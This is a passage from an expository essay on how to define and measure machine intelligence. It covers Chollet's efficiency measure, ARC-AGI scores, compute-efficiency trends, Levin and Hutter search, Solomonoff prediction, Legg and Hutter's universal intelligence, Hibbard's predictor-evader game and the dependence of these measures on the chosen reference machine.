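- *P* stands for priors, the relevant information built into the system at the start.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training.

Chollet expresses *G*, *P* and *E* as fractions of the solution's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. The system starts with 200 of those bits, so *P* is 0.2, and training supplies another 300, so *E* is 0.3. If the shortest program that fits the training examples perfectly still lacks 500 bits of the solution, *G* is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner that needed the same information twice would have an *E* of 0.6, and its fraction would fall to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. A system with the whole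 solution built in has nothing left to generalise, so *G* is 0 and it scores zero, however well it performs.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that assume nothing beyond what people know from infancy about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry. He also says scores are meaningful only relative to a chosen range of tasks, and he prefers tasks that matter to people. His measure of efficiency therefore still uses a human frame of reference.

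Chollet's formula does not include computing, though he lists efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk as optional additions. Without these, a system that uses a whole data centre to learn a rule from three examples scores as well as a child who learns it from the same three. His definition therefore fits poorly with the argument from blind search, which was about saving computation.

### Results on the ARC tests

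Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, defines efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it hasn't seen before. It uses moves as a single stand-in for data, time, computing and risk, partly because they allow people and machines to be compared directly.

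When the games came out, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. By early September the best score was almost 100 per cent. The following scores come from *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
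| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which preserves only the notes a model writes, at a cost of $26,098 for the whole run. With OpenAI's own memory features, it reached 99.9 per cent for $18,817. Crediting a gain in efficiency to a new model therefore requires keeping the surrounding software fixed.

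ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of moves on each level as the human baseline. At its highest reasoning effort and with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. But this run cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,350 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. GPT-6 Astra therefore needed fewer moves than people but much more money and energy.

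Costs also vary widely among machines. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. For this reason, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task. ARC Prize's annual competition limits computing directly. ARC Prize reported that the best entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. The best entry of 2026 solved 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and it too can run offline.

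These results may not measure intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. ARC Prize itself does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, and points out that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals. A system could learn such games faster than any person and still be bad at choosing which problems are worth working on.

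### Gains in training and research

Efficiency in training AI models is easier to tie to practical results. Researchers usually ask how much computing it takes to train a model of a given capability, and how fast that amount is falling. Holding capability constant over several years is difficult because each benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

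$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Only differences on the scale matter, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope, α, to 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

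One number cannot describe a model fully. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their capability score predicted and worse on one that involves images. But the overall ranking does not seem to depend much on the choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch AI's index, which uses this method, with a measure built from other benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

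To estimate progress in efficiency, Ho and colleagues write capability as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. They estimate *k* from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, which gives an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

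$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

Only three model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, had enough data to estimate *k*, and the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement per year. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. On the central estimate, leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year and would have gained about 0.3 with no increase in training computing, which fits Kaplan's view that algorithms drove most of the recent gains.

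AI systems have themselves contributed to such savings. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in the code that trains Gemini. The routine ran 23 per cent faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. To keep speeding up its own training, a system has to find improvements in many parts of it.

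Larger savings may come from choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming by giving 20 models eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a language model. Each model describes an experiment, and the same coding agent runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best of them set the baseline.

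A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

By contrast, the final scores in the same runs, measured relative to the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. The two results are compatible because returns diminish within a run. When the last 20 hours of an expert's work add only a little to the score, a model that is slightly better overall can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier, which is a large gain in efficiency.

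Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They found no component new to the literature in 540 submissions by models, or in any of the human submissions. The models gained by tuning and combining known methods well. They were worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was just noise. In real research the scoring rule is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

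### Searching through every program

These measurements show large savings but not how much more could be saved. Computer science has some general answers, starting with an improved version of blind search that Leonid Levin described in 1973. Levin's search applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. In round *k*, a program of *l* bits gets 2 to the power *k* − *l* steps, and all programs start over in the next round.

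Suppose the problem is to find a factor of 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Imagine that only three programs exist and that each trial division takes one step. Program A is 1 bit long and loops forever. Program B is 2 bits long and tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, which would take 88 steps. Program C is 3 bits long and works down from the square root, trying 92, 91, 90 and then 89, so it needs only 4 steps. (Real programs for these jobs would be much longer.)

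| Round | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 53 |

Program C finds the factor in round 5, after the search has taken 53 steps. That is about 13 times as many as C alone would take but fewer than B alone, and nobody had to know in advance which program was good. In general, if a program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, the search needs at most about 4 × 2ˡ × *t* steps, plus the time for checking answers. The multiplier 4 × 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so on large problems Levin's search takes at most a constant multiple of the steps any other method needs. However, that constant is more than 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits.

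Marcus Hutter published an algorithm in 2002 that reduces the multiplying factor to 5. It applies to any precisely defined function, including those whose answers are hard to check. Part of its time goes to working through all possible proofs, looking for one which shows that some program computes the function within a certain number of steps. Another part works out which of the proven programs has the best time limit for the input in question, and the rest goes to running that program. For every program that has such a proof, with time limit *t*(*x*) on input *x*, Hutter showed that

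$$\text{total time}\le 5\,t(x)+d\cdot(\text{time to compute }t(x))+c$$

The constants *d* and *c* depend on the program but not on the input. They reflect the computation needed to find the program and its proof, and *c* grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as this sentence, makes *c* larger than 10³⁰⁰, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

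A measure of efficiency has to count constant overheads, because practical systems differ in them. If intelligence were only efficiency on ever larger inputs, Hutter's algorithm would be close to the most intelligent system possible for precisely defined problems, although it would never finish a useful job. Levin's search tries short programs first because it has no other information about them. A system that has learned enough to describe the right program in 20 bits instead of 100 cuts the search by a factor of 2⁸⁰, so its search is less blind and more like expertise.

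### Floors and problems without them

In 1967 Manuel Blum published a proof that some problems have no fastest program. For any computable amount of speed-up, such as from 2 to the power *t* steps down to *t*, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is at least that much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. With this speed-up, if one program takes a million steps on a large input, another takes about 20, and on a still larger input a third program improves on the second by as much again. The time on any single input cannot keep falling forever, because each new program may be faster only on larger inputs than the last.

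Hutter's result is consistent with this because it compares his algorithm only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved. For Blum's functions, faster programs exist that his algorithm never finds. Blum constructed these functions to prove his theorem, and there is little reason to expect everyday problems to behave like them. But they rule out a limit on efficiency that holds for every problem.

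Many ordinary problems require a minimum amount of computing. Adding up *n* numbers, for example, requires reading all of them. Problems can also require a minimum amount of data. To identify the right one of 1,000 hypotheses with yes-or-no experiments, even a perfect reasoner may need 10 experiments, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 cases.

In 2026 AI found ways to compute the Fourier transform with fewer operations, then proved a limit on how few are possible. The transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Calculating it directly for *n* samples takes about *n*² operations, and the fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer than *n* log *n*, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).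 On 24 November it proved that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough for linear circuits, a standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and that no such circuit can reduce this by more than a constant factor. A computer has checked the proof.

For a signal of about a million samples, ignoring constant factors, the direct method takes about a trillion operations, the 1965 method 21 million and the new one 4.7 million. The new method's advantage over the 1965 method grows slowly as the signal gets longer. Constant factors can outweigh this advantage, so the new method may not be faster on today's computers. A more intelligent system could still reduce the constant factor, design faster chips or notice that an approximate answer would do. It could not improve on the growth rate within that model, so efficiency on this task cannot distinguish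 a system that knows the best method from one that is far more intelligent.

### Whether a faster mind is a smarter one

Faster chips make any program quicker without changing what it does, and Chalmers, as noted earlier, does not count this as a gain in intelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) distinguishes processing speed from universality, by which he means a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn many things, but he argues that they would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they worked on it. If that is right, a chimpanzee running a million times faster would just reach the same limit sooner.

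Hall also gives the best reason to hesitate. At the rate at which computers were improving, he expected a human-level program to run 1,000 times as fast after ten years on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in 10 minutes and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He found it hard not to regard such a mind as strictly more powerful than a human one. Whenever a problem has a deadline, a faster mind can solve more of them. (Hutter's 2012 paper on intelligence explosions adds that if a whole simulated society sped up together, its members would notice nothing.)

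The dispute is easier to settle once we specify the resource. A sped-up copy of a mind is more efficient only in its use of time. It takes the same number of computational steps as the original and, if it works in the same way, needs as many examples and experiments. Speed can still improve other kinds of efficiency, because a faster mind could think more before a deadline. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while it waited for its experiments, its efficiency with experimental computing rose by a factor of 1.38. The confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no effect, but the model's efficiency multipliers also rose across its ordinary settings as it reasoned for longer.

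Hall suspected that speed helps some minds more than others. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He thought the average person may fall just short of universality but that the scientific community has reached it, since there seems to be no limit to what science can learn. A few centuries of progress are weak evidence for that. A thousand fast copies of one scientist might also share the same blind spots, and Hall recognised a similar danger in a single mind that becomes set in its ways.

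If Hall is right about science, future machines will be faster than people and have more memory, but they will not understand anything that people could not eventually learn. Efficiency would then be the only kind of intelligence to measure above the human level. If he is wrong, a machine might understand things that people never could, and comparing their speeds would leave out the most important difference.

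### What counts as an improvement

On an efficiency measure, a system is more intelligent than its predecessor if it gets the same results with less of some resource. Denis, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, defined self-improvement similarly in an October 2008 reply to Mahoney, as finding a method of solving problems that uses less memory and time. Modest improvements like AlphaEvolve's change to Gemini's training code count by this measure, even if the trained model can do nothing new. In Chollet's terms, the change improved the process that produces skill, but only on one of the optional additions to his definition, since the model still needed as much data.

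Choosing which resource to measure is harder when a system uses less of one but more of another. Claude Opus 5 used fewer hours of chip time when it thought for longer, but its runs cost 53 per cent more. Money offers a common unit, but the cost of a run can change for reasons unrelated to the system's intelligence, such as a rise in the price of electricity.

Comparing the efficiency of two systems also requires a result that both can reach. Chollet says learning efficiency cannot be compared between systems that end up at very different skill levels. Jaffe and Sherburn ran into the same problem, because a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for how far it exceeds that score. They worked around this by comparing models from different periods with different reference points and multiplying the ratios, which works only if each reference point overlaps with the next.

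A successor might prove a theorem that its predecessor could not prove with any amount of computing anyone would give it. In principle, the predecessor could still find the proof eventually by blind search, so the ratio between the two running times would be finite. But nobody could measure that ratio, because the search might take longer than the universe has existed.

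## Formal measures based on predicting sequences

A machine cannot be compared with people on a task that people cannot do, and two systems can be compared on efficiency only if both can reach the same result. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proposed mathematical definitions of intelligence that avoid both limits. Most of these build on a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

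### The case for prediction

Even an examiner much less capable than the system being tested can score its predictions, because the sequence contains the right answers. The examiner can also make the test harder without limit, because there is no most complicated sequence. The examiner can therefore compare two systems even if one predicts sequences that the other never will. The theory also describes a best possible predictor, so the scale has an upper limit that doesn't depend on human performance.

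Prediction is also part of most other intelligent behaviour. In the 2006 technical report *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg points out that an agent seeking future rewards has to predict which actions will lead to them. IQ tests also involve prediction, for example in questions about the next number in a series.

### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

Many rules fit any observed sequence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The usual reason for preferring 10 is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is best.

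Solomonoff made this principle exact. He treated every program as a hypothesis about the sequence, and gave a program of *l* bits a weight of 2 to the power −*l*, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin *l* times. The weight of a sequence that begins with *x* is then the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

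The probability that the next digit is 0 is *M*(*x*0) divided by the sum of *M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1). Suppose that the digits so far are 0101 and that only three programs exist. A 3-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 5-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 1s, and a 4-bit program prints only 0s. The 4-bit program is ruled out because its output doesn't match the digits so far. The other two have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of 4/5. If the next digit is 0, only the 3-bit program remains.

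A predictor that always guesses the digit with more weight makes few mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because all the programs that agreed with the guess were wrong. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another, so at most 2 to the power −*m* is left after *m* mistakes. The shortest program for the true sequence is never eliminated, and if its length is *K*, its weight is 2 to the power −*K*. The predictor therefore makes at most *K* mistakes. If a 500-bit program prints the binary digits of π, the predictor makes at most 500 mistakes on the endless sequence, with no information about π built in.

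Changing the reference machine adds at most the length of an interpreter to this limit, so a 2,000-bit interpreter could raise it from 500 mistakes to 2,500. For this reason, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction works with any universal machine. This conclusion holds for long sequences, but a predictor could get all of the first thousand digits wrong and still stay within a limit of 2,500 mistakes.

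No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Some programs print a few matching digits and then stop printing while they keep running, and no general procedure can determine whether such a program will ever print another digit. His method is therefore an ideal against which to compare real predictors.

### A test built from letter series

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used these ideas to build an intelligence test, later named the C-test. Its questions look like those in an IQ test, but each has a calculated difficulty. Kolmogorov complexity would be the natural measure of difficulty if anyone could compute it. The test instead uses a measure due to Leonid Levin, called Kt, which also counts running time. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give the formula

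$$Kt(x)=\min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}\{\,|p|+\log_2 \text{time}(p)\,\}$$

A 20-bit program that prints the series in 1,024 steps gives it a Kt of at most 30. Kt is computable because it counts running time, so a search can stop a program once it has run too long to beat the best one found. Apart from a constant, Kt is the logarithm of the number of steps that Levin's search may need, so the search takes about twice as long for a series whose Kt is one bit higher.

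*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints some of the questions. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the answer is g. In every question, one explanation is much simpler than the others, which makes the right answer unambiguous and less dependent on the choice of reference machine.

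*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) reports that people's scores on the test were closely related to their IQs. This is good evidence that the calculated difficulties capture something that IQ tests measure in people, but weaker evidence about machines. Legg and Hutter warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a few special-purpose routines and be almost useless at anything else. A program written for letter series could do the same on the 1998 test.

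Their main criticism is that the test is passive. The test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next, but succeeding in the real world requires more than being "an insightful spectator".

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They had already turned this definition into a formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward serves as the goal, much as food does when people train animals, so the test works for agents that don't understand language.

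Adding up rewards requires deciding how much future rewards count. An agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round has 90 points after 100 rounds, while one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 each and then earns 1 per round has only 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter let the definition of each environment determine how much later rewards count, requiring only that its rewards never add up to more than 1.

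Let *V*(*A*, μ) be the total reward that agent *A* can expect in environment μ, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(A)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(A,\mu)$$

The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate, including those with random events. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

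Three small games show how the formula works. Each game has ten rounds, and the agent plays 0 or 1 in each round. Each success gives a reward of 0.1.

- In the button game, playing 1 always pays.
- In the alternation game, adapted from Legg and Hutter, a play pays if it differs from the agent's previous one.
- In the π game, the agent is paid for naming the next binary digit of π, which the game then reveals.

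The learner starts with 0, repeats any play that earned a reward and switches after one that didn't. The reciter ignores the rewards and plays the binary digits of π, which begin 1100100100. The complexities in the table are invented, since real programs for these games would be much longer.

| Game | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Reciter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
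| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Digits of π | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.294 | 0.178 |

The reciter plays the π game perfectly, but the learner has the higher total because it does better at a simpler game, which therefore has more weight. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score for the same reason. The learner never masters alternation because it doesn't connect a reward with the play before the one that earned it. If another learner made that connection and earned 0.8 in the alternation game, with the same results elsewhere, its total would be 0.331.

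Universal intelligence measures reward in general, and sequence prediction is a special case. The right answer in the π game is the same whatever the agent does, while in the alternation game it depends on the agent's last play. Other environments require planning. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. In the round after climbing, the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting in that round. An agent that looks only one round ahead never chooses to climb.

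The weights reflect Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which answering "yes" wins $10 in each of the first twelve rounds and gets the player shot in the thirteenth. For a player who has seen only the twelve wins, "yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a less observant player might survive by saying "no". An intelligence measure should reward good guesses on average, so it must give more weight to environments where simple patterns continue.

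AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it gives every environment consistent with its experience so far a weight of 2 to the power −*K*. It then calculates the expected future reward of each possible action, assuming that it will also choose well later, and takes the action with the highest. AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor from observing to acting, and is also uncomputable. No one knows where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that human brains are quite specialised and might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

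### Prediction against an opponent

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) objects to these weights. Nearly all the score comes from a finite number of simple environments, so skill in hard ones counts for little. The score also includes rewards from the first round, before an agent has had time to learn. In an earlier paper, Hibbard had argued that short programs deserve more weight when they serve as answers, because simpler explanations are better. But the programs in Legg and Hutter's formula serve as questions, and longer ones are usually harder.

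Hibbard's alternative is a game between a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. Each then sees what the other chose. The predictor has learned to predict the evader if it wins every round after some point. Ordinary sequence prediction is the case where the evader ignores the predictor's guesses.

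Evaders fall into levels according to how much computing time they use. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. Hibbard suggests starting with small limits. At level 50, for instance, evaders take fewer than 50 steps in every round. At level 150, they may take up to about 50n steps in round n. At higher levels, the limit grows even faster as the game goes on.

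A predictor can in principle reach any given level. In round *n*, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for as long as the level allows. It drops those that don't match the evader's play so far, then uses the first one left on its list to make its prediction. Each wrong program can cause only one mistake before it is dropped, and only finitely many programs come before the right one, so the mistakes eventually stop. However, no predictor whose computing time Hibbard's levels cover can reach every level, because an evader with enough time can simulate the predictor and always do the opposite of what it predicts.

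Hibbard also gives a version in which both players are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An evader with one state can remember only the predictor's last guess, so there are only four such evaders: they play always 0, always 1, the last guess, or its opposite. A predictor could list them in that order, follow the first one that fits the moves so far, and play 0 if none fits. If the evader treats the missing guess before the first round as 0, this predictor makes at most two mistakes, all within the first three rounds. But an evader with two states can defeat it by alternating between 0 and 1. Hibbard would give the predictor a score of (1, 3), where 1 is the level it has mastered and 3 is the number of rounds it needed. A higher first number or a lower second one means more intelligence.

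This scale has no top. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) note that for any predictor, it is easy to construct another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more. They also distinguish the idea of ranking evaders by how fast their running time grows from Hibbard's particular list of growth rates. They call that list somewhat arbitrary, and a different one gives a different measure.

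A more serious weakness is that a predictor can reach higher levels just by using more computing. The same method works at level 50 and, with a larger time limit, at level 150. Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important component of an agent's score. On an efficiency measure, this change alone would not count as an improvement.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable sequence and has a short definition, but no computer can run it. Legg asked whether some short program that a computer can run might do almost as well. He allowed the program unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes. The complexity of an endless sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

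Simple programs can learn some very complex sequences. If a million coin tosses precede an endless run of zeros, a program that always predicts 0 makes about half a million mistakes and then none. Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It states that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n* itself:

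$$K(p)>n-c$$

Here *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n* or the predictor *p*. The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the predictor, like those generated by Hibbard's evaders.

1. A short program can run *p*, see what it predicts for the next digit and print the opposite. Repeating this produces a sequence on which *p* is always wrong.
2. The program for this sequence consists of *p* and a few fixed instructions, so the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*.
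3. By assumption, *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It never learns this one, so this one must have a complexity greater than *n*.
4. Therefore *K*(*p*) + *c* is greater than *n*.

Guessing at random does not help much, because the program can print whichever digit *p* is less likely to predict.

Legg also shows that a predictor needs little more than *n* bits. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print endless sequences. It runs all the programs of up to *n* bits side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then follows one that fits the data. Storing the number takes about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits, or about 1,020 bits for *n* = 1,000, plus a constant for the instructions.

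A further theorem states that every consistent formal system of mathematics has a limit *m*. For every *n* greater than *m*, some predictors can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n*, but the system cannot prove this of any of them. If it could, a program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that a particular predictor learns all these sequences, and print that predictor. The program needs only fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes a little more than log₂ *n* bits to write down, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But no such predictor has a description much shorter than *n* bits, so for large enough *n* this is a contradiction.

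Legg estimates that *m* is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He concludes that beyond some point, progress on very general predictors must come from experiment, and he extends the conclusion to agents that seek rewards. Some sceptics have used the result to argue against self-improving AI, though it rules out only proofs about such predictors, not the predictors themselves.

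The theorem's practical importance also depends on sequences that take an enormous time to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed program learns every sequence whose *n*th digit some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*. Sequences that take longer will hardly ever come up in practice. However, after 100 digits that short program runs all programs of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg suggests limiting the resources of both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, and taking into account how quickly the predictor learns. He expects the resulting theory to be much harder to analyse.

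### Dependence on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that it can be large. For any environment, one can build a universal machine that simulates it when given the one-bit program "1". Every other useful program must start with a long string of zeros, followed by an ordinary program. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together can have as little weight as one likes.

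For example, the π game could have the program "1", and the programs for the other two games could each start with four extra zeros. The button game's program would then be 6 bits long and the alternation game's 7. The learner's total would fall to 0.218 and the reciter's would rise to 0.510, reversing their ranking although neither agent had changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved much more general results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behaviour scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI can score close to zero when the measure uses a different machine from the one AIXI uses. They show this by giving almost all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again and any other first action leads to the maximum reward.

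A bad machine can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour. Suppose AIXI uses a machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed set of rules means zero reward forever. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI then expects breaking the rules to earn at most about 0.01, so it follows them as long as it expects to earn more by doing so. It never finds out that the penalty isn't real, because an agent that obeys the rules observes the same things either way. For example, if the rules predict only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half.

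Pure prediction does not have this problem. A predictor sees the correct digit after every guess, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor's wrong belief therefore leads to a limited number of mistakes. This is a strong reason to prefer measures of prediction to measures of reward, at least for long sequences.

One way to avoid choosing a reference machine would be to drop the weights and compare agents environment by environment, as in the activity-by-activity ordering of machines. Leike and Hutter show that this method can't rank any two agents whose behaviour differs in a way that affects their rewards, because each does better than the other in some environment.

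Equal weights do not help either. If all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, every method of prediction gets 1.5 digits right on average. Hibbard proves a similar result for environments that have a limited number of states and never return to an earlier one. If all such environments of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard's result shows that anyone who wants a single average score must still favour some environments over others, even if Occam's razor is not the reason.

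Another response is to look for a natural reference machine. The physicist Markus Müller imagined a random process that moves between machines and is more likely to make a move when one machine can imitate the other with a short program. The natural machines would be those where the process spent most of its time once it settled down, but he found that it never settles. Requiring machines to have short interpreters for one another also fails, because someone still has to choose the starting machine. This requirement may not even exclude the bad machines. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI follow fixed rules whenever their expected reward is above 0.01, and it can run the original machine's programs with only 7 extra bits.

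Hibbard prefers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and to set a minimum and maximum program length. This would make the environments more like the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar results. Such a measure can no longer be called universal, but its bias can be inspected.

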